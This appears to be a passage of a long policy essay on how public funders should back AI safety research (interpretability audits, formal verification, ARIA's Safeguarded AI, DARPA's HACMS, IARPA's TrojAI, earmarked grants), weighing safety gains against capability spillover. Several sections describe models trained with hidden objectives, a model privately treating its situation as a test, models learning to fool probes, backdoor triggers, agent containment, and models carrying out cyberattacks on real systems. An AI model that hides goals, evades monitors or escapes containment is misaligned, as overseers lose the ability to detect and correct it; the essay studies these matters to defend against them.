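In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden fault and ask an investigator to find it. A tool's value is how much better the investigator does with it than without it.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four teams and a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth team failed, but it could only send the model prompts. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the successful teams could see the training data as well as the model's internals.

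*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the AI investigator, but it did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Barez and colleagues likewise report that activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, gave AI investigators no clear benefit.

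Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) got better results with a newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one model to describe activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. If the second model succeeds, the description must have contained the information needed to rebuild them. Investigators using this tool beat the baselines on an automated auditing test. Anthropic also used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods, which was necessary because the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions.

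Researchers planted the faults in all these games. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can depend heavily on how the faults were planted, and that a tool's success may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. The Opus 4.6 audit is therefore better evidence of usefulness than another success on planted faults would be, though it gives no success rate.

A much simpler method, using probes on a model's activations, has had the clearest practical success. In January 2026 Anthropic described a system for blocking jailbreaks that includes such probes. Together with other changes, they cut the computation the system needs to a fortieth of an earlier version's, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Probes need little computation because the model has already calculated the activations.

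#### Use in training

Companies can also use these tools to improve their products. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported using probes to reward a Google model, Gemma 3 12B, for avoiding false statements. The trained model was 58% less likely to make things up and did about as well as before on standard tests. Truthfulness is valuable for safety, but it also makes a product easier to sell. A model trained against a probe may also learn to fool the probe instead of dropping the unwanted behaviour. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

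#### The sceptics

Sceptics doubt that anyone will fully understand a large model. Researchers proposed an explanation for a small, much-studied network that had learned some abstract algebra, others replaced that explanation, and a third group showed that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence. If a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception, deception could still be in the other 70%. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues add in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard way to check its experiments. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly right but not comparable.

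Some leading researchers have changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems. The team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse than plain probes at detecting harmful requests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar move by Anthropic's team.

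Potts replies that the sceptics have a case against particular techniques but very little against interpretability itself. Lindsey gives more concrete reasons to continue. Companies often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic has also had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems, where it needed to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, even imperfect interpretability tools could become essential.

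### Whether to publish the findings

US agencies generally require papers from their grants to be free to read, so a public funder has to consider who else will use them. H3 appeared within a year of the induction heads research, and safety researchers' alarm about it was one reason for a debate that Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) set out in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*

The main argument for publishing is that the field is small and needs help. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wants a large, thriving field that includes academics with no particular interest in safety, and thinks secrecy would hinder that. Academics also need publications to build careers. One commenter compared interpretability tools to cars and guns, which improved through thousands of small changes by people who used them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving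 six months sooner if everybody could then look inside their models.

The opposing argument is that the field has been harmless only because it has achieved so little. One contributor, who signed as Lucius, thought alignment might require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who could do that could probably build much stronger models too. Hobbhahn and Chan agree that the benefits for safety and capabilities probably rise together. They add that a few papers will account for most of the effect, so publishing five minor findings without harm is little evidence that publishing a major one would be safe.

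One proposal is to show risky work to a small trusted group first and publish the rest widely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go further and keep the research inside a large community whose members promise not to use it for capabilities. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, suggests that researchers often avoid work that would be too risky to publish. Casper also notes that many interpretability methods make models perform worse, and considers those especially worth publishing.

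Each option has drawbacks. Open publication gives every developer the finding at once. A six-month delay might have held H3 back by six months, but it would also have held back safety researchers. Restricting results to a trusted group would worsen the problem that Lan and colleagues describe, since fewer people could catch a mistake, and it would favour groups with the right connections.

Companies already publish many of their tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, did the same for an improved method of reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. A public agency would gain little by withholding similar tools. It should publish auditing methods by default, but when a finding explains why one architecture outperforms another, it should ask for an outside review with a deadline of perhaps 60 days. Open-access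 rules apply once a paper is published and usually allow a short delay before then.

### Spillover beside the safety gain

Under the earlier formula, a grant favours safety if *m* × *b* / *a* is smaller than *C* / *S*. The shares in this table are guesses, but the differences between the rows are large enough to be useful.

| Kind of research | Share serving safety (*a*) | Share serving capabilities (*b*) | Highest *m* that favours safety, narrow figures | Highest *m* that favours safety, broad figures |
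|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for auditing and monitoring | 0.8 | 0.1 | 76 | 3,200 |
| Open-ended study of how models work | 0.4 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 395 |
| Study of what limits an architecture | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 44 |

Induction heads give a rough idea of *m* for open-ended study. Suppose hybrid architectures like Nemotron's give every developer 10% more progress for one year, which is generous, and induction heads deserve 5% of the credit. The discovery then brought capabilities forward by 0.5% of a year, or about 44 hours. Suppose also that $100 million of open-ended research produces one such discovery. On the narrow figures,

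*m* = 0.005 × 41 / (0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 5

This is below the limit of 9.5. The same $100 million would add about 0.9% to a year's safety research, nearly twice the gain in capabilities. If induction heads deserved 10% of the credit instead, the two gains would be about equal.

Auditing and monitoring tools favour safety by a much wider margin. *AuditBench* gives reason to doubt that 80% of such work would help, but if only 40% did, the limit on *m* would still be 38. Open-ended research probably favours safety too, but so narrowly that one important discovery could reverse the balance. An official who wants safety to gain more than capabilities should therefore spend most of the interpretability money on tools that find real faults better than prompting does, and pay for studies of architecture from the general AI research budget.

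## Verification and robustness research

An interpretability tool can find a fault in a model, but a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model has no faults. Formal verification can rule out a whole class of faults if someone can define that class exactly. It has worked very well on some ordinary software but has barely begun to work on large AI models. The programs that check proofs are also good for training AI systems to reason, so a grant for verification can advance capabilities too.

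### A small proof

Suppose an engineer writes a program to control the pump that fills a water tank. The specification is that the water must stay between 20 and 90 centimetres deep. The model of the environment assumes that customers draw off between 0 and 4 centimetres every minute and that the pump adds 6 when it is on. Each minute, the program turns the pump on if the depth is below 50 and off otherwise.

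The engineer could simulate a thousand days and still miss the one sequence of events that empties the tank. A proof covers every sequence at once, by showing that a depth between 46 and 56 will still be in that range a minute later:

- Below 50, the pump is on, so the depth rises by 2 to 6 and ends between 48 and 56.
- At 50 or above, the pump is off, so the depth falls by 0 to 4 and ends between 46 and 56.

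If the tank starts at 50, the depth never leaves the range. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and arithmetic, no matter who or what found the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a checker can be just a few hundred lines of code, so people can trust the checker without trusting an AI that wrote the proof.

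The proof's practical value depends on how accurate the model is and what the specification covers. If a burst pipe drains 10 centimetres a minute, the depth falls by 4 centimetres a minute even with the pump on, and a tank at 46 centimetres drops below 20 in seven minutes. The proof is still valid, but only for a tank without a burst pipe. It also doesn't guarantee clean water, because the specification doesn't cover water quality.

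Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for a faulty model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* in each step, a system with a perfect proof meets its specification for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, that guarantees only about 59% over a year.

### Why learned systems are harder

Engineers could probably verify a neural network that controlled the tank, because it would need only one input. Even a small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has about 10^1888 possible versions. Verification tools analyze whole ranges of inputs instead of trying them individually, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. In a common design, each unit is either active or inactive for a given input, so a network with 300 units has up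 to 2^300 patterns of activity, or about 10^90. The tools can quickly dismiss most of these patterns in a small network, but nobody can do this for a large language model.

The specification is often a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. It is hard to specify that a chatbot should never give harmful advice, for example, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. An engineer could instead specify an easier-to-measure proxy for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system optimizing against such a proxy may satisfy the specification and still do harm.

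Three of their examples show how quickly the problem grows:

| Task | What someone would have to prove | What the model would have to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program from one language to another | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw | The permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Driving a car | The car follows a ranked set of rules, and a smaller set in unfamiliar conditions | Other road users, the weather and the car's own parts |
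| Diagnosing disease | The diagnosis is right and the treatment works | The human body and the patient's surroundings |

Researchers have already solved simple cases of program translation. A proof about diagnosis would need a model of human physiology that no one has.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of ways a person might behave and proving that the system is safe for all of them. If the set is too wide, almost no useful system will pass, and if it is too narrow, somebody will do something that isn't in it.

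Critics object that the world is too complex for any such model to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. The first reply is good, but the second is weaker because the AI's own model of the world could be accurate and still be impossible for a person to read or check.

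A more practical approach is to leave the AI unverified and prove something about the system around it. A neural network could run the pump without restriction while the depth was between 30 and 80, and a simple verified controller would take over outside that range. The engineer could then prove that the water stays between 20 and 90 without knowing anything about the network.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

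The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, set out in 2024 to build such systems for much harder tasks. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, directed the programme. It aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work on infrastructure such as power grids while a verified "gatekeeper" let through only actions that met a specification. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

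ARIA's £59 million programme had three parts: languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to train AI systems to use them; and applications. ARIA (2024) opened the first part with a £3.5 million funding call. It planned a single £18 million grant for the machine learning part, to go to an organization with governance strong enough to keep it working for the public good.

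In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant just before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model had been more capable than expected, and that general models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no team. The grant's additionality had therefore fallen close to zero. ARIA moved the money to the tools, which companies had less reason to build.

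Two further reasons are more political. Nora Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme had also counted on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, a hypothesis that ARIA now calls false on its *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA therefore dropped a planned call for applications in the physical world and chose cybersecurity instead. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became an adviser.

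These changes moved the programme from safety technology towards defensive technology, in Sandbrink and colleagues' terms. A gatekeeper protects people only if whoever runs the AI agrees to use one, whereas a hospital can install verified software without asking any AI company. But the new programme offers less protection against an AI that causes harm by means other than a computer attack.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity projects offers £20 million. Each team gets £2.5–3.5 million and works in eight-week cycles. The team builds and verifies a piece of software for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, so a team that completed eight cycles could spend £1.6 million on computing, about half of its grant.

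By late 2026 ARIA had funded eight of these projects, on targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Applications were still open and reviewed every quarter, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. ARIA's *Funded projects* page also lists active theory projects, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents and one at Birmingham on proofs about systems that involve chance. The first cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026, so it is too early to judge them. The programme ends in 2027.

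### The helicopter that resisted attack

The best evidence that verified software can work comes from an earlier American programme, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). It began with a hobbyist's quadcopter that a team of hackers could take over remotely. DARPA's *HACMS* case study describes how researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code using formal methods and divided its main computer into separate partitions, after which the hackers failed to get in.

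The researchers moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack it, but the hackers quickly reached its flight-control computer. After the researchers secured the helicopter in the same way, the hackers spent six weeks attacking it without success. DARPA then gave them control of the partition that ran the camera, but they could not break out of it. They failed again while two test pilots were flying the helicopter, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it flew.

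DARPA is reporting its own success, and a hostile government could spend far longer than six weeks on an attack. The test is still unusually convincing, because the same kind of attack had worked before the change and the hackers started the final rounds with access to the system. Computerworld reported that the aircraft project cost US$18 million over four and a half years, which is cheap for military research.

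These methods have remained rare because proofs take so much work. The helicopter's partitions depended on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart). ARIA estimates that verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take more than 100,000 person-years. The HACMS researchers avoided most of this work by proving that the partitions would stay isolated and writing much of the other software in languages that rule out common errors.

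seL4 is still in use. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified drone software on top of it in a simulated surveillance mission with several aircraft, as part of a later DARPA programme called PROVERS. The Air Force has also chosen the MQ-9 Reaper drone to try out DARPA's verification tools. DARPA hopes they will shorten software testing, which typically takes 12 to 18 months for an upgrade.

A company could use the same design to contain an AI agent. If the agent ran in a partition as isolated as the helicopter's camera, even a highly capable agent could not reach the rest of the computer through a software fault. It could still misuse access the company had given it, or persuade an employee to copy something out of the partition.

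#### Systems that learn

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme tried to extend assurance to vehicles and robots that contain learned components, which Boeing's helicopter did not. Engineers would write a provisional safety case when they designed such a system, then monitor the system and update the case as it encountered new conditions. NSF later funded university research on similar problems through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

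The programme mainly produced methods and a research community rather than a dramatic demonstration. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox, workshops and a competition for programs that verify neural networks. The competition was still running in 2025 and lets researchers compare their tools fairly, but the tools can only handle networks that are tiny compared with a modern language model.

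### Proof checkers as a source of rewards

A company that trains a model by reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's attempts. Human judges are slow and expensive, and a model can learn to win a judge's approval without being right. Ordinary software tests are automatic, but a model can learn to write code that passes the tests and fails on other inputs.

A proof checker avoids these problems. The model proposes a proof and receives a reward only if the checker accepts it. A company can repeat this millions of times without anyone reading the proofs. The model can also learn from libraries of earlier proofs, and every new specification gives it another problem to train on.

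Dalrymple and colleagues propose a training loop in which language models translate mathematics and computer science papers into formal statements and a second model tries to prove them. The successful proofs help train both the translator and the prover. The researchers consider this fairly safe because the prover would interact only with a proof checker and would have little information about the rest of the world.

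Companies have no reason to keep to that restriction, because they can use the same exercises to train a general model, and ARIA expects them to do so. In its 2025 interview, Dalrymple says that frontier companies are eager for new, challenging tasks, and that ARIA will publish its tools so these companies can use them to improve formal reasoning. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable. ARIA may be right, but part of its safety budget will help train the strongest AI models.

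### How much of AI mathematics needed formal proof

Public money paid for much of the early work on proof assistants, the programs in which people write and check formal proofs. In the 1970s Robin Milner's group at the University of Edinburgh developed the idea that only a small, trusted core of the program should be able to mark a theorem as proved. In the 1980s researchers at Inria, France's public computing institute, started Coq, now called Rocq. Leonardo de Moura began a newer assistant, Lean, at Microsoft in 2013, using a logic similar to Coq's. Academics and volunteers then built Mathlib, a library for Lean that contained more than 200,000 theorems by 2025.

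Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from Mathlib and then from attempting millions of problems translated into Lean. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored at silver-medal level. Public research led fairly directly to this AI capability, although Microsoft and Google paid for important steps.

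This line of research soon became less important. In July 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing ordinary mathematical prose, without a proof checker. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown that much simpler rewards could teach a model to reason. It trained an early version of its R1 model on mathematics questions with known answers and programming tasks with tests, and the model's accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

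Formal proof has since been useful for checking general models' results. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Lean confirmed the proof. General models later solved long-standing research problems. A checker can spare mathematicians the work of refereeing such results, but that doesn't mean the models needed a checker to become good at mathematics.

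Most of the progress between 2024 and 2026 probably did not depend on formal proof, but companies seldom reveal what they train on, and formal exercises may have helped the general models too. These exercises could also matter more in future, because a company can easily check a numerical answer but not a long argument or a program that has to work in every case.

As a rough calculation, suppose a $100 million grant for verification tools replaces no other funding, and half of the results lower the risks from AI. On the narrow 2026 figures, the grant adds 0.5 × 0.1 / 4.3, or about 1.2%, to a year's safety research. Spillover would cancel that gain if the tools brought all AI capabilities forward by 1.2% of a year, about four days.

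Christiano guessed that early work on RLHF and language models sped up AI progress by a few days, when the field was much smaller. To have a similar effect now, a new set of proof tools would have to be about as important to an industry that already has Lean and can write its own training exercises. This seems unlikely, but the margin between the safety benefit and the capabilities gain is small enough to matter. A funder could widen it by paying first for finished, verified software, which protects people as soon as they install it, and later for large collections of training exercises.

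### Verified software against a stronger attacker

AI is already changing the balance between attack and defence. ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser within two weeks, 14 of them serious. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute had hardened the network and not planted a way in.

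Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but the side with the better model or more computing power then has the advantage. Defenders also have to repair every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. If a proof shows that software cannot enter a dangerous state on any input, even a far more capable model cannot find an input that causes such a state.

Verified defence would also be good even if a rival had it. A criminal gains little from a firewall that nobody can break into. Some governments would lose a way to spy on one another, which they may see as a drawback.

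The guarantee applies only to attacks that work by sending data to a program, which ARIA estimates account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. An attacker can still trick an employee into revealing a password or tamper with a supplier's product. A compiler can introduce a fault when it turns verified code into instructions for the chip, and the chip can leak secrets. ARIA pays a team of attackers partly because a specification may omit a danger that its writers didn't foresee.

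AI could remove the main historical obstacle to verifying software, its cost. ARIA cites a large 2025 benchmark in which models had to write programs that met 12,504 specifications and prove that they did. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a lot since then. But somebody still has to write a specification that describes what people need, and most organizations run old software that has no specification.

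A funder should therefore choose a few programs that many people depend on, such as firewalls, encryption libraries and the software that isolates AI agents. The cost of each proof is then spread over millions of users. Companies have a weak incentive to pay for these proofs because much of the benefit goes to others, so many of them probably wouldn't be written without public money.

### Hidden backdoors and adversarial attacks

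Robustness research also covers attacks on the AI model itself. An attacker might alter a few pixels in an image so that the model misidentifies a road sign, or plant a backdoor during training so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a secret trigger.

DARPA's *GARD* (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) programme aimed to defend models against altered inputs. According to DARPA, attackers need less and less knowledge of the model and keep overcoming stronger defences. The programme's most lasting results are tools for testing defences. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, lists a testbed called Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and a set of images for studying patches that fool object detectors. All three are available to researchers. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA also gave defensive tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

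The US intelligence agencies' research funder, IARPA, took on backdoors in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. Teams received models, some with backdoors and some without, and had to tell them apart. NIST ran their detectors on hidden test models and published a leaderboard. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two methods that worked:

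- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast and works best on small models.
- Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct the input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing but held up better as models grew.

Success on the leaderboard didn't always carry over to new backdoors. Four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose backdoors almost always worked. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a very small sample, and detectors in an earlier round barely got worse on a similar test. Still, an attacker who can try a backdoor many times may accept one that often fails.

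Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. The programme's teams could weaken backdoors, but nobody could be sure that a treated model was clean. They also found "natural" backdoors in models that no one had attacked. For example, a model may learn to recognize cows partly by the grass around them. These shortcuts caused false alarms, but an attacker could exploit them too, so methods for detecting backdoors can also reveal ordinary safety flaws.

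Reese and colleagues conclude that today's large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The programme barely reached models with more than seven billion parameters. Its datasets remain useful for research. It also found that simple probes could detect backdoor behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers, and these results may be more relevant to current models.

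### When robustness is more than accuracy

A model can fail on unfamiliar inputs because its overall accuracy is low. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for the ImageNet test by following the original procedure. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but the ones that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too. Funding research to improve accuracy would therefore have raised scores on both sets of photographs.

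Taori and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two effects in 2020:

effective robustness = accuracy on unfamiliar inputs − the accuracy typical of models that do equally well on familiar inputs

Effective robustness is how much better a model does on unfamiliar pictures than is typical for models equally accurate on familiar ones. If models that get 80% of familiar pictures right usually get 68% of unfamiliar ones right, a new method that scores 80% and 72% has an effective robustness of four points. A larger model might score 88% and 77%, but if 77% is typical for a model that accurate, its effective robustness is zero. When Taori and colleagues compared 204 image models, most methods meant to add robustness against natural changes added little or none. Training on larger and more varied datasets sometimes helped, but companies do that anyway.

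The case for public funding is much stronger when an opponent chooses the input. The best image models correctly classify nearly every picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained a model to resist tiny, deliberate changes to those pictures, but it got only 74% right under attack. They projected that more computing would raise this figure slowly until it levelled off at around 90%, which makes scale alone a poor defence even for a simple task.

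Scale helps even less against backdoors. Reese and colleagues found that models much larger than their task requires give an attacker more room to hide a backdoor, and a backdoored model can be as accurate as a clean one until the trigger appears. A company that buys or downloads a model therefore can't rely on accuracy scores to detect a backdoor.

A funder can apply this distinction before awarding a grant. If applicants promise that a model will cope better with fog, new hospitals or unfamiliar accents, they should show that it does so better than equally accurate models. If they promise protection against an attacker, the funder should pay independent testers to design new attacks after seeing the defence. The largest gap TrojAI left is the lack of a hidden test of this kind for backdoors in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A public laboratory could run one without telling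 developers what triggers to look for.

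## Grants earmarked for safety and alignment

A hidden test for backdoors would help everyone who buys a large AI model, but no single buyer has much reason to pay for it. Agencies can fund such work through grants reserved for safety projects. These grants seem the most direct way to advance safety more than capabilities. Their value depends heavily on whether researchers use them for projects that other grants would not have funded.

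### Why companies do too little safety research

Kyle Myers explains in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019) that firms do less basic research than society would like because they find it difficult to capture the full value of their discoveries. Suppose a new method of detecting deception in AI models would cost $30 million to develop. It would be worth $10 million to each of five AI companies and $200 million to everybody else. The total benefit would be $250 million, but no company will develop the method alone, because it would lose $20 million by doing so. The five could share the cost at $6 million each, but each would do better still if the other four paid.

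The same problem affects capability research, but a company can sell a more capable model and keep its methods secret. Safety is harder to charge for, because many of the people an accident would harm are not customers.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that AI safety research has the features that usually lead to underinvestment. Its results are mostly ideas, which spread to rivals more easily than machinery does, and a company has to pay for the research before it knows what it will get. Trout expects the largest shortfall in exploratory research, such as work on fundamentally new designs for AI systems, while companies already refine established methods such as RLHF.

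Trout considers public grants essential but thinks the compulsory insurance described earlier could help too. If AI companies jointly owned the insurer, it could do safety research for all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but acknowledges that insurers would not fund speculative designs unrelated to the products they cover. Public funders would still have to pay for those.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), an NSF workshop report, also argues that safety suits government funding because it is hard to turn into revenue. Many participants depend on such funding, so their support is weak evidence, but their reasoning is consistent with the economic argument.

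Some safety topics already have money. Anthropic alone may use about $1 billion of compute a year for safety, and some of that research also makes Anthropic's products more attractive. A public grant adds much less when it funds work that companies find profitable than when it funds work that mostly benefits other people.

### What it takes to change a researcher's topic

A neglected topic needs researchers as well as money, but most scientists have already specialized in something else. Myers measured how much funding it takes to get them to change topics, using NIH calls for medical research proposals. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared these topics with what scientists published before and after applying.

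Myers estimated the effect of winning a grant by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply for grants to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change topics. Scientists presumably apply for a grant in an unfamiliar area only if they think the possible funding is worth the trouble of changing direction. Myers calculated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, a common size of change in the data. That is far more than any of the NIH's usual grants pay.

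An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), measured the change differently. It found that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

Familiarity with the topic also influenced who applied much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as large an effect as being at the 80th percentile. A safety call will therefore mostly attract people whose research is already close to safety.

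At $4 million each, the official's $100 million would shift the research of 25 scientists by 30%. AI researchers may well be cheaper to move than biomedical ones, since many of them need only computing power and their field changes quickly. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost of targeting.

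*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) recommends funding people who already work on a topic, because its results suggest that researchers who move to unfamiliar topics may produce less influential work. This advice is hard to follow for long in a small field such as AI safety. Once the experienced safety researchers have enough money, a funder that wants more safety research has to bring in newcomers.

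Doctoral students should be the cheapest researchers to bring into safety, because they have not yet specialized. Myers notes that almost no major funder pays for established scientists to change direction, since grants are nearly always for producing research. A safety programme could pay a professor's salary for a year of retraining and require only a research plan at the end.

Money for a topic may also not be enough without other support. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers and found that they often changed direction between receiving a grant and publishing the results, partly because of chance discoveries, failed experiments and collaborators. One researcher compared some funders to trains, which can reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Coburn recommends flexible grants, longer-term security and support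 for collaboration. Flexible grants are riskier in AI safety than in medicine, because a project that is free to follow any promising result could end up advancing capabilities. A programme could let teams change their methods freely but require approval before they change their aim.

### Old work under a new label

Researchers can also answer a call for proposals by describing their existing work in its terms. The evidence on this is indirect, and none of the studies below is about AI.

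Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Researchers whose funder chose the theme changed topics more than similar researchers who chose their own. Both groups tended to return to their original interests when the money ran out.

The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence that targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland changed recipients' research topics more than open grants did. The study looked at everything the recipients published. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the researchers' work as a whole changed much less. This could be because researchers credited the grant in whichever papers happened to fit it, or because they carried out the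 new project alongside their old ones.

A Swedish study gives the most reason to doubt that earmarked grants lead to research that would not have happened anyway. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared winners, rejected applicants and similar researchers who had not applied. Winners and rejected applicants moved towards the topic of the call by about the same amount, and both moved further than those who had not applied.

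Writing the application may have changed the applicants' plans. If so, a safety call is good value, because an agency can influence many more researchers than it funds. But the applicants may already have been moving in that direction, and then the agency paid largely for a change that would have happened anyway. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have fully separated these explanations.

Relabelling also frees money for other research. A professor who wins a safety grant for work already under way no longer needs a general AI grant, so the agency can give that grant to somebody else. Suppose $60 million of a $100 million safety programme pays for work that general AI grants would have covered. If the agency divides the freed $60 million the way NSF's computing directorate used to divide its AI money, about an eighth goes to trustworthy AI and the rest to capabilities. Suppose also that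 80% of the results from the other $40 million serve safety and 20% serve capabilities.

| On the narrow 2026 figures | No relabelling | $60 million relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| New money serving safety | $80 million | $39.5 million |
| New money serving capabilities | $20 million | $60.5 million |
| Gain in a year's safety research | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Highest *m* that favours safety | 38 | 6 |

The programme still favours safety unless its spillover into capabilities is fairly strong, but by a much smaller margin than its title suggests. An agency could estimate how much relabelling occurs by tracking rejected applicants. If they carry out the same safety projects with other money, the programme adds little. The agency should also look at everything the winners publish, because counting only the papers that credit the grant will make the programme look more successful than it is.

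### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF planned to spend $20 million on its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme over fiscal 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Applicants could request up to $800,000 for three years, or up to $1.5 million for four years if they proposed to test their methods on a real system.

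NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, contains one of the clearest attempts to keep capability research out of a safety programme. It excludes projects that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy. Under this rule, NSF would reject a proposal for a more accurate pedestrian detector but could fund a monitor that stops a car when its camera shows something unfamiliar. *Safetywashing* later drew a similar distinction between safety benchmarks and general capability.

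NSF also required applicants to explain what safety meant for their system, under what conditions it would hold, and how they would check. If a proposal lacked these parts, NSF returned it unread. Such requirements make it harder to relabel other work as safety research, since a team that has only measured accuracy would have to design a new test.

The rule has two gaps. It allows a safety method regardless of its other effects, so the car monitor would qualify even if its main effect was to let a company sell driverless cars in more cities. It also allows projects that another funder would pay for. A separate rule excluded research on protecting systems from attackers, perhaps because NSF funds security research elsewhere. That ruled out much of the work on jailbreaks and backdoors, where public money can add a lot.

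#### What NSF funded

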